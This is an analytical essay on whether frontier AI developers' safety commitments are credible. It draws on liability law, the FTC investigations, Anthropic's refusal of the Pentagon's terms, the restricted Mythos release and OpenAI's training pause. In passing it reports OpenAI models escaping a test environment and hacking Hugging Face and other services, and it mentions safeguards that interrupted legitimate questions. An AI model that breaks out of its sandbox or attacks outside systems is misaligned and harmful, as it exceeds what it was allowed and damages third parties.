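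Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. The last column uses that rate.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 24 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual revenue (about $2 billion at this rate) | 11 days |

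If delaying a model for a week cost Anthropic 1% of that week's revenue, it would lose about $13 million, 13 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. A developer that cared only about the fine would break its safety framework rather than accept the delay. But a finding that it broke the law could do more damage than the fine, because customers, investors and other regulators could use the finding against the company.

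The state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a judge could strike one down. Congress could also override state laws, though the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI rules. The Next Web has since reported that a draft federal bill circulated by Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording wasn't precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

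### Investigators and attorneys general

*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) made the FTC's investigation of the two companies public on September 30, 2026, the day after the White House accord. On October 14, the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, each was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies.

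Investigators can compare what a company told customers with what its staff were telling each other once they have both sets of documents, which outsiders reading a safety policy can't do. The possibility of such a comparison makes it riskier to publish a false statement, even if the FTC never brings a case.

Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Testimony matters because lying under oath is a crime, and executives can't answer through a press office. The FTC hasn't accused either company of deception, and it may be more interested in the break-ins by AI models than in the companies' safety statements.

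On the day the FTC sent its demands, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia went further and sued OpenAI in their own state courts. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the suits rest on state consumer protection laws. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of deception, saying that "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe" while the chatbot does these things.

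The word "safe" could be hard to litigate. OpenAI could argue that no reasonable user takes it to mean that nothing will ever go wrong, and the company has said that "no system can be perfect". The states would have a stronger case if they could show that OpenAI knew about particular dangers and didn't mention them, or described a protection that didn't work as the company claimed.

The states' suits against OpenAI could lead to much larger penalties than those in SB 53. *Eight States Sue OpenAI* notes that a similar legal strategy won $942 million from Meta. But the suits concern harm to ChatGPT's users, so they create a financial risk for false claims about teenagers and medical advice, and very little for breaking a promise to withhold a model that could help build a weapon.

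### Does liability make developers vaguer?

A developer can avoid liability for a false claim by telling the truth or by saying less. In the earlier example, the honest developer expected to gain 85 from a specific claim after allowing for mistaken penalties. Suppose a vague claim carries no legal risk. If outsiders hardly notice the difference and reward the vague claim with 90, both the honest and the dishonest developer will choose it. If outsiders realize that anyone can make the vague claim and reward it with only 30, the honest developer will still make the specific claim.

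Mistakes by courts can change this. If courts punished a quarter of true claims, a specific claim would bring the honest developer only 25, so it would stay vague even if outsiders were skeptical. California's good-faith exemption reduces this danger, though it also gives dishonest developers an excuse.

The effect of penalties for false statements also depends on whether the law punishes silence. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* disagreed about whether its ban on false statements would discourage developers from discussing catastrophic risk. One argued that the ban does more good than harm if developers have to publish enough detail anyway. The details in Anthropic's share-offering filing support this argument, since investors can sue over omissions as well as lies.

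There is some evidence that developers keep their legal obligations separate from their broader promises. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in the voluntary policy, California couldn't penalize it for failing to follow the compliance framework. The state could still act if Anthropic made false statements about how it managed catastrophic risk.

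Anthropic introduced the voluntary policy as a public commitment in March 2025, but the July 2026 version calls it "our voluntary framework". Lawyers may have wanted the softer wording, or Anthropic may have been responding to critics who said that promises it could amend weren't commitments. A company that could be fined over any line of its policy would also have good reason to leave out ambitious goals, which could be an innocent explanation for keeping two documents.

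Vague wording in a safety commitment can make it easier for a developer to deny having broken it. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act on its own over long periods.

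Anthropic also says in its filing that regulators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than "less transparent competitors". A company would have a reason to make this complaint even if it were inaccurate. If it is accurate, developers who are candid face more scrutiny, and the easiest way to avoid it is to disclose no more than the law requires.

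## Contracts refused, releases delayed and training paused

Even when lawyers keep a developer's statements vague, outsiders can look at what the developer gives up. A developer that refuses a contract, delays a model's release or stops a training run loses money or time, whatever it has promised. But companies also do these things for ordinary business reasons, so a large loss alone doesn't show that a developer is sincere.

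### Claude, GPT-4 and ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and published a system card with its next major model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023. CSET used the two companies as a case study in its 2023 brief on costly signals. It judged that Anthropic had made its safety commitment more credible by holding Claude back until another company released a similar product. In CSET's view, OpenAI's system card was a less successful signal because the launch of ChatGPT had already pushed competitors to cut corners.

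CSET uses the term "multivalent signaling" for sending more than one signal, and warns that the signals can contradict each other. A system card costs very little compared with what a successful product earns, so people who saw both the card and the product launch had good reason to pay more attention to the launch.

The brief classed Anthropic's lost revenue as an installment cost. The loss may have been enormous in hindsight, since ChatGPT made OpenAI famous within weeks. But in the summer of 2022 hardly anyone, including at OpenAI, expected a chatbot to become so popular. Anthropic knowingly gave up only the much smaller amount that a chatbot seemed to be worth at the time. CSET notes that signals can be "inadvertently costly".

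An insincere developer might have waited too. Anthropic was a small company with little experience of selling products, and it may not have had the computing power to serve many users. The end of the delay is also consistent with either sincerity or insincerity. Anthropic said it didn't want to speed up a race, and by March 2023 other companies had already started one. But a company without that concern might also have entered the market once ChatGPT had shown how many customers there were.

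Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, was on OpenAI's board. According to a New York Times report summarized by Futurism, Sam Altman reprimanded her in an email, saying that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the FTC was investigating the company over a data breach. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* cites a New Yorker account in which Altman then played directors against each other to force her out. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

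Altman had reason to worry about how regulators would interpret the paper. People expect a director to defend the company, so they take a director's criticism more seriously than an outsider's. The dispute also showed other directors that such criticism could hurt them, so their silence on safety is now less reassuring.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

American defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use and accept "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

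On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On February 26, Amodei described these threats publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* and refused anyway. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company.

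Anthropic sued in March. The first two columns of the table are based on its executives' court statements, as reported in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Some of the amounts overlap.

| Business at risk | Executives' estimate | Had Hegseth threatened it before Anthropic refused? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million a year | Yes |
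| All public-sector business | More than $500 million a year | Yes |
| A partner's project for the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100 million | Yes, by threatening to bar it from other agencies |
| Negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million | No |
| The whole company's revenue in 2026 | "Multiple billions of dollars" | Partly |

The executives had a reason to give high estimates, because Anthropic was trying to convince a judge that it needed urgent protection. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington was not persuaded and described the harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. By September, Anthropic was saying that the designation had cost it billions in lost business.

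Meanwhile, the company's annualized revenue grew from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it confidentially filed to go public, according to the news aggregator Particle News. A $3 billion loss would be about 21% of the first figure but only 6% of the second.

To judge Anthropic's intentions, outsiders need to know what it expected to lose when it refused. Suppose that refusing earns any developer goodwill worth 100, and that government retaliation would lose it 1,000. A developer that thinks there is a 5% chance of retaliation expects to lose 50, so even an insincere one would refuse for the goodwill. A developer that thinks there is a 50% chance expects to lose 500, so it would refuse only if it valued the restrictions themselves at more than 400. If the retaliation comes, both developers lose 1,000, so outsiders can't tell from the loss how much either was willing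 to sacrifice.

Anthropic knew that refusing would cost it the Pentagon's business. It had also heard the wider threats, but may not have expected them all to succeed. Amodei pointed out that they contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a security risk and the other that it was essential to security. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published on the day of the blacklisting, called the designation "legally unsound" and told commercial customers that it wouldn't affect them. So Anthropic probably expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars and saw some risk of losing billions.

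Anthropic then had a second chance to give in, with a much better idea of the consequences of refusing. Negotiations continued after the blacklisting, and on March 4 a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here." A day later, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) still insisted on both restrictions. If agreeing would have ended the blacklisting, Anthropic knowingly accepted in March a loss it hadn't fully expected in February. The judge in California, Rita Lin, thought the government had conceded that accepting its terms on February 27 wouldn't have prevented the penalties, but Anthropic didn't know that when it refused.

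### Would other developers have refused?

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised its concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time of the blacklisting. This difference between suppliers makes Anthropic's refusal more informative than a pledge that every developer signs, but it doesn't show that the other suppliers were insincere. They may have believed that an elected government should decide how to use the technology, or that their own contracts had enough safeguards. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", and later apologized for the memo's tone.

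The Pentagon accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its own public relations. Anthropic did gain customers after the dispute, and if it expected to, its refusal was less of a sacrifice than it looked. Fear of liability could also explain part of the decision. Anthropic said that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and a mistake that killed civilians could have ruined its reputation. This fear explains the restriction on surveillance less well, because people who were surveilled might never find out that Claude had been involved.

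The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop a prohibited use. It risked a lot of money for terms it would have struggled to enforce, which suggests it was acting on principle or seeking publicity more than managing a risk to itself.

Even if Anthropic refused on principle, the refusal is evidence only about those principles. Its terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations, and in the same month it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. A company may be willing to lose money over surveillance but not over the risk that its future models will be hard to control.

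The courts have disagreed about the blacklisting. In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority considered the designation reasonable after Anthropic's refusal (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

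Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic sincerely cared about safety. If the September ruling stands, refusing the Pentagon will be riskier for every developer. Refusals would then be stronger evidence of sincerity, but fewer developers would refuse, and a smaller one might give in only because it couldn't survive the penalty.

### The restricted release of Mythos

In April, Anthropic decided to keep Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was extremely good at hacking, from the public. This was a smaller sacrifice than refusing the Pentagon's terms, and motives other than safety could more easily explain it. According to the University of Maryland, Anthropic gave selected technology partners access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defenses before less responsible groups had similar models.

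Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, writes that Anthropic later "released that model anyway", and by mid-June the government had made the company withdraw it. The restriction therefore delayed public release by less than ten weeks. Anthropic hasn't said how much revenue it lost. If its annualized revenue that spring was $30 billion and a public release would have added 10%, the delay cost it roughly $250 million a month, or a little over $500 million at most.

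A shortage of computing power could also explain the restriction. Particle News reported that rapid growth in demand had strained Anthropic's supply, and a company that can't serve everyone may prefer to say that its model is too dangerous to release. Suppose that 30% of developers are sincere, and that 60% of sincere developers would restrict a model like this for safety reasons, compared with 10% of insincere ones. An outsider who sees the restriction should raise their estimate of the chance that the developer is sincere from 30% to 72%. If half of all developers, sincere or not, would have restricted the model anyway because they were short of chips, the estimate should rise only to about 38%.

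How a developer rations access is some evidence of why it is limiting access. A developer that was only short of chips would probably sell access to whoever paid the most, whereas Anthropic chose partners who could use Mythos for defense. But those partners included large technology companies, which are also good customers. The date of the public release is weaker evidence, because Anthropic was securing more computing power and preparing to sell shares around the same time.

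An insincere developer would also have worried about lawsuits if criminals used its new model to break into hospitals or banks. And it might have seen a political opportunity, because restricting the model gave the government a reason to deal with Anthropic again. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos and gave government partners access. On April 17, it discussed working together with the White House, less than two months after the President had called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs".

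### Withdrawals ordered by the government

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers didn't get them back until July 1. The withdrawal was costly, but it isn't evidence of sincerity, because an insincere developer would have had to obey too. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order. This doesn't suggest the company was insincere, since a careful company would also object if it believed its safeguards were adequate.

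On November 30, Anthropic decided to postpone its newest model by six weeks. Outsiders can learn more from this delay, which the company announced as its own decision. At its third-quarter rate of about $183 million a day, Anthropic takes in about $7.7 billion in revenue over six weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue by 5%, the delay costs the company about $385 million. It may lose less if customers wait, or more if they switch to a competitor.

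Anthropic gave security as its reason for delaying the model. An insincere company would also delay a model that wasn't ready to sell, and a security problem could be why it wasn't ready. The delay would be better evidence of sincerity if the weakness endangered only people who weren't Anthropic's customers.

### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused training, which is rarer than delaying a finished model. The pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the training process strengthens whatever behavior earned high scores. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped this kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale.

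OpenAI had two reasons. In July, its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. Preliminary evidence also suggested that an upcoming model called Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for hacking ability, the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI hadn't confirmed a Critical rating, though some accounts report one.

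OpenAI promised in its framework that when a model reaches the Critical level, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that some safety experts thought OpenAI's models might already have reached that level. OpenAI paused much of its work on Astra but continued some training and testing under stricter security.

On a favorable reading, OpenAI acted on early evidence when it could have waited for a firm result. A skeptic could say that OpenAI avoided having to stop completely by leaving the rating unconfirmed. California law requires OpenAI to follow its published framework, so the pause wasn't entirely voluntary, though the possible fine is too small to have mattered much.

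OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. At that rate, a developer with a fixed supply of chips that monitored all its work could do about 17% less of it. This continuing expense may be better evidence than the two-week pause, because it attracts less publicity and OpenAI could quietly reduce it later.

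Still, an insincere developer might well have paused after its models broke into other companies' systems. A second break-in would have meant more lawsuits and customers leaving. Legislators were also stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and several senior safety staff, including its head of safety systems, had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort but argued that more researchers would have quit without it.

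These pressures explain a short pause better than a long one. Any company might need roughly two weeks to repair its test environment. An insincere developer would find it harder to keep its largest run on hold after the repairs, until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. A version of Astra was publicly available by mid-November, so whatever OpenAI gave up, it didn't keep the model off the market for long.

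Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said in a 186-page report that it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards described there. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. Both companies and every other frontier developer had signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier, so it was the pause that set OpenAI apart from Anthropic, though not necessarily as the more sincere of the two. Toner, whose 2023 paper had compared Anthropic favorably with OpenAI, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign and said that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. A developer with better safeguards needs less time, so Anthropic may have had no reason to stop, but it may also have been too confident.

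## How a reputation for safety pays developers

Anthropic lost contracts by refusing the Pentagon's terms, but it also gained many new users. If developers can expect to gain more from a sacrifice than they give up, insincere developers have reason to make it too. So how much outsiders can learn from a safety claim depends partly on the reputational return, meaning the customers, recruits, investment and political goodwill a developer gains by being thought safe.

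Developers say that safety helps sell their products. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, argued at a Wired event in December 2025 that the market would reward safe AI, since no customer asks for a less safe product. That is probably true, but customers may not pay much for safety, and the safety they want may not be the kind that prevents catastrophes.

### Business customers

Business customers bring in the most money. *2026* (2026), a report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital company that has invested in Anthropic, estimates that enterprises spend $177 billion on deploying AI, more than four times the size of the whole market a year earlier. A bank that lets a model talk to its customers has a reason to prefer a careful developer, because it doesn't want the model to leak their data or invent loan terms.

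Ramp, which manages corporate cards and bills, publishes the share of its business customers that pay each developer. The December and January figures below come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), the March figures from Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*, and the April figures from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
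|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |

Anthropic's growth had already sped up before the Pentagon blacklisted the company at the end of February. Ramp noted that growth sped up after the blacklisting and took this as a sign that the government's threat hadn't deterred businesses. Ramp puts Anthropic 11 points behind OpenAI in February. If OpenAI's share that month was between its January and March levels, Anthropic's was about 24% or 25%. Anthropic therefore gained roughly 5 points in February, nearly all of it before the blacklisting, and roughly 6 in March.

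A better product explains most of this more easily than a better reputation does. Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026), published two weeks before the blacklisting, attributes the surge to a coding product that had gone viral early in the year. It also warns that Ramp's customers are more enthusiastic about technology than most businesses.

Ramp counts companies rather than dollars, so its figures can rise while large customers reduce their spending, as some of Anthropic's did. In the court statements that The Standard reported, Anthropic's chief commercial officer said that more than 100 business customers had contacted the company expressing "deep fear, confusion and doubt" about being associated with it. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million.

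Price and performance seem to matter more to most businesses than anything a developer says about safety. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes the cost of switching between models as minimal and points out that OpenAI's coding tool does the same tasks for less. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI was regaining ground and businesses were choosing models for their performance, price and data restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, the head of Mill, calling the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, Mowshowitz blamed unpopular models, a strong competitor and objections to how long Anthropic keeps customers' data, and did not include the promise to pause that Anthropic had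 dropped in February.

Customers may even pay to have fewer safeguards. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic was promoting new models whose safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, while OpenAI was warning customers that its new model's safeguards might stop legitimate work. Some users of Anthropic's models would also see about 60% fewer interruptions related to cybersecurity. Anthropic's safeguards may have become better at recognizing harmless questions, with no loss of protection. But customers can't see whether the protection is still as good, although they do notice interruptions.

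### What consumers will pay for

Researchers can estimate what a feature is worth to people by asking them to choose between products that differ in price and features. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) asked each participant six times to choose one of two imaginary AI assistants or neither. The assistants varied at random in monthly price and three other ways.

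| What the participants wanted to avoid | What avoiding it was worth per month |
|---|---|
| Human reviewers reading their conversations | $11.20 |
| Sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| The developer training models on their conversations | $2.97 |

These sums are large compared with a typical subscription of about $20 a month, but participants in the experiment did not have to pay them. Price was the main reason for 38% of the choices.

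Trust may have more effect on whether people will pay for AI than on how much they will pay. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about handing everyday tasks to AI, people who trusted AI more had higher odds of being willing to pay something each month (odds ratio 1.52). Among those willing to pay, people with more trust didn't offer significantly more. If this also holds for trust in a particular developer, a reputation for safety would bring that developer more paying customers rather than higher prices.

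Neither study covered catastrophic risks. People who pay for privacy get all the benefit themselves, whereas a model's refusal to help build a biological weapon benefits everyone, including people who pay nothing. One person's subscription also barely changes the chance of an attack. A purely selfish customer would therefore pay for privacy but let others pay to prevent catastrophes.

Some people pay extra to protect strangers. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira tested this in American grocery stores for *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015). They put either a Fair Trade label, which promises better terms for farmers, or a generic label on the same coffees. The Fair Trade label raised sales of the two most popular coffees by almost 10%. When the researchers raised the labeled coffees' prices, sales of the more expensive one held steady after an 8% increase, but sales of the cheaper one fell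 by 30% after a 9% increase. If AI customers are similar, a developer with a reputation for safety could charge some of them more but lose the rest to a cheaper rival.

### What the Pentagon dispute did for Claude

The dispute is the best evidence so far of how consumers respond when a developer takes a costly stand. A few days before the blacklisting, 6% of American adults said they used Claude and 44% said they used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

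The table shows daily changes on Friday, February 27, when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and on Saturday, when users were reacting to OpenAI's own Pentagon deal. The changes are US estimates by Sensor Tower, which tracks apps, published in Lee (2026), *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. The last column combines the two daily changes.

| | Friday | Saturday | Both days |
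|---|---|---|---|
| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% | +107% |
| Claude subscription revenue in the app | +28% | +25% | +60% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% | +18% |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% | −1% |

The number of people deleting ChatGPT rose 295% that Saturday, and one-star reviews rose 775%. Claude became the most downloaded app in the country. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) attributed this partly to calls on social media to dump ChatGPT. In the first week of March, Anthropic said that more than a million people were signing up each day, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

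OpenAI lost much less than these percentages suggest. ChatGPT had only about 2% fewer daily users in the United States than the week before, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Claude had also been rising in Apple's American app store rankings before the blacklisting. Lee puts it at 124th on January 28, and it had apparently reached the twenties by February 22. Anthropic had recently made switching easier by adding a feature that imports a user's history from other chatbots.

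Many of the new users were probably adding a chatbot to those they already had. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, found that people routinely keep two or three and can switch easily. Of the 14 people who had made Claude their main chatbot, 11 had come from ChatGPT. People who switch this easily could also leave Claude if they lost faith in Anthropic.

The gains lasted at least until May. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) cites card payment data from about 28 million Americans, which show that the number of people paying for Claude rose about 75% between January and mid-May and kept growing after the March spike. Some of that growth came before Anthropic refused the Pentagon in late February, so the refusal can't explain all of it. ChatGPT was also still better at keeping the people who signed up.

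Anthropic's executives expected the refusal to cost the company more than $150 million a year in Pentagon business. At $20 a month, about 625,000 extra subscribers would bring in $150 million a year. If 7 million people signed up in that first week, about 9% of them would have had to subscribe and stay for a year to reach that total. If only 5% did, they would have brought in $84 million. New subscriptions may therefore have covered much of the loss of Pentagon business, but nowhere near the "multiple billions" that Anthropic's finance chief said the government's actions could cost in 2026.

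*Pathways to AGI* (2026) suggests that the surge is a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market are aligned, as the company has always claimed. The surge supports this claim on the issues of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are easy to understand and made headlines for weeks. But in the same month, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, and few consumers seem to have noticed. A developer that watched both events would learn that the public rewards a well-publicized refusal but hardly punishes a company for weakening its policy.

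The surge also makes the next refusal harder to interpret. Anthropic couldn't have known in February that its app would reach the top of the app store. A developer that now turns down a similar contract has seen that happen, so it might be hoping for the same reward.

### Recruits

A reputation for safety can help a developer hire people who could work anywhere. Jan Leike and John Schulman went to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, though Schulman left Anthropic within a year. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. It also reported that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff over two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI.

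Anthropic's rapid growth and shares that were becoming extremely valuable may also have attracted workers. To isolate the effect of its reputation for safety, a researcher would need to offer similar people the same job at the same pay from companies that differed only in how safe they seemed.

Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a real company for *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019) and advertised data-entry jobs, varying the pay and whether the advertisement described the company's socially beneficial work. Describing the socially beneficial work attracted 25% more applicants, about as many as a 36% pay increase would have. The people it attracted were also more productive and did better work. The jobs were short-term and modestly paid, so the percentages may not carry over to AI researchers who can earn millions.

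Unlike customers, recruits find out what the company is like after they join. A researcher who accepted lower pay to work on safety will notice within months if the company gives the safety team no computing power, and can then resign and tell others why, as Leike did. So an insincere developer can't benefit from misleading recruits for as long as it can from misleading customers. But an employee who would lose valuable shares by leaving, or who believes that a rival would be worse, may stay and say nothing.

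### Investors and regulators

Investors in other industries put money into companies with a good reputation. In 2016 the research company Morningstar began rating the sustainability of more than 20,000 mutual funds from one to five globes. Hartzmark and Sussman found in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (2019) that investors moved more than $24 billion into the funds with five globes and took more than $12 billion out of those with one. People in an accompanying experiment expected the top-rated funds to perform better, but Hartzmark and Sussman found no evidence that those funds did.

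AI investors might value safety because a disaster would be expensive, but they also lose money when a developer slows down. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that global markets dipped in September after four leading American developers endorsed a possible pause in AI development. At the time, people expected Anthropic to seek a $2 trillion valuation, which depended on rapid growth. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and then $11.5 billion in a single quarter, according to *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (PYMNTS, 2026).

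Anthropic's filing commits the company to hosting outside evaluators but makes the other steps in the Pacing the Frontier proposal depend on the rest of the industry. Mowshowitz criticized the filing for playing down Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. The modest language suggests that Anthropic didn't expect investors to pay extra for caution, since it would otherwise have advertised its caution, but lawyers might have preferred such language whatever investors wanted.

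Political goodwill can be very valuable to companies that fear regulation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) that American companies cut toxic emissions faster in states with more members of environmental groups, where stricter laws were a more serious threat. This kind of good behavior is real, but it may stop when the threat goes away.

For AI developers, a reputation for safety can also be a political liability. The Anthropic filing warned of regulatory action, "heightened scrutiny" and "political backlash" over the company's views, Stanciuc reported. Trump's adviser David Sacks has repeatedly dismissed calls for oversight as "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies want rules that hold back their competitors. Olson explains that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead. The investor Gavin Baker made a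 similar point about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but accepted that Amodei was sincere.

Sincere and self-interested developers could make the same proposal, so officials can learn little about a developer's motives from the proposal alone. A developer could make its proposal more informative by including a rule that would hurt its own business more than its rivals'.

### What happens when being believed is worth more

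These returns change what a developer has to do to prove its sincerity. In the earlier example, being believed was worth 100, and each unit of visible safety effort cost a sincere developer 10 and an insincere one 25, so 4 units were enough to tell the two apart.

Now suppose larger contracts raise the value of being believed to 200. At 4 units, an insincere developer would spend 100 to gain 200, so it would copy the sincere one. The sincere developer now needs 8 units to set itself apart, which cost it 80 instead of 40.

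A signal that large may not exist. A developer can't publish more than all its test results or give an auditor more than complete access. Suppose the maximum visible effort is 5 units, which would cost an insincere developer 125. If outsiders kept trusting every developer that made 5 units of effort, every insincere developer would do the same and gain 75, and outsiders would learn nothing from the effort.

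Outsiders would probably become more skeptical before that happened. If a developer's benefit is proportional to outsiders' belief that it is sincere, copying stops once the benefit no longer exceeds the cost. Suppose 30 of 100 developers are sincere, being fully believed is worth 200, and copying costs 125. Copying stops after 18 insincere developers have joined in. At that point, 30 of the 48 developers making the effort are sincere, so outsiders' belief is 0.625 and the benefit is 125, equal to the cost.

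| Value of being fully believed | Insincere developers that copy 5 units (of 70) | Chance that a developer making the effort is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 18 | 0.63 |
| 250 | 30 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 42 | 0.42 |
| 417 or more | 70 | 0.30 |

In the last row, every developer makes the same effort, so outsiders are back to the 0.30 they began with. Sincere developers are as sincere as before and behave the same way, but their signal no longer sets them apart because the reward for it grew while the largest available signal stayed the same.

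If a hostile government reduces the value of a reputation for safety by 40, being believed is worth only 60. An effort of 2.4 units is then enough to separate sincere developers from insincere ones, and it costs a sincere developer 24. A political backlash therefore makes it easier to tell who is sincere, but leaves sincere developers worse off.

### A reputation as a bond

A larger reward can also keep a developer honest, because the developer has more to lose. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) describes how customers can rely on a company's promise of quality when no court will enforce it. In its account, customers pay more than the product costs to make and stop buying if the company cheats. The company keeps its promise if the future profits it would lose are worth more than what it would gain by cheating. The extra profit works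 like the refundable deposit discussed earlier, except that the company forfeits future income instead of money it has already handed over.

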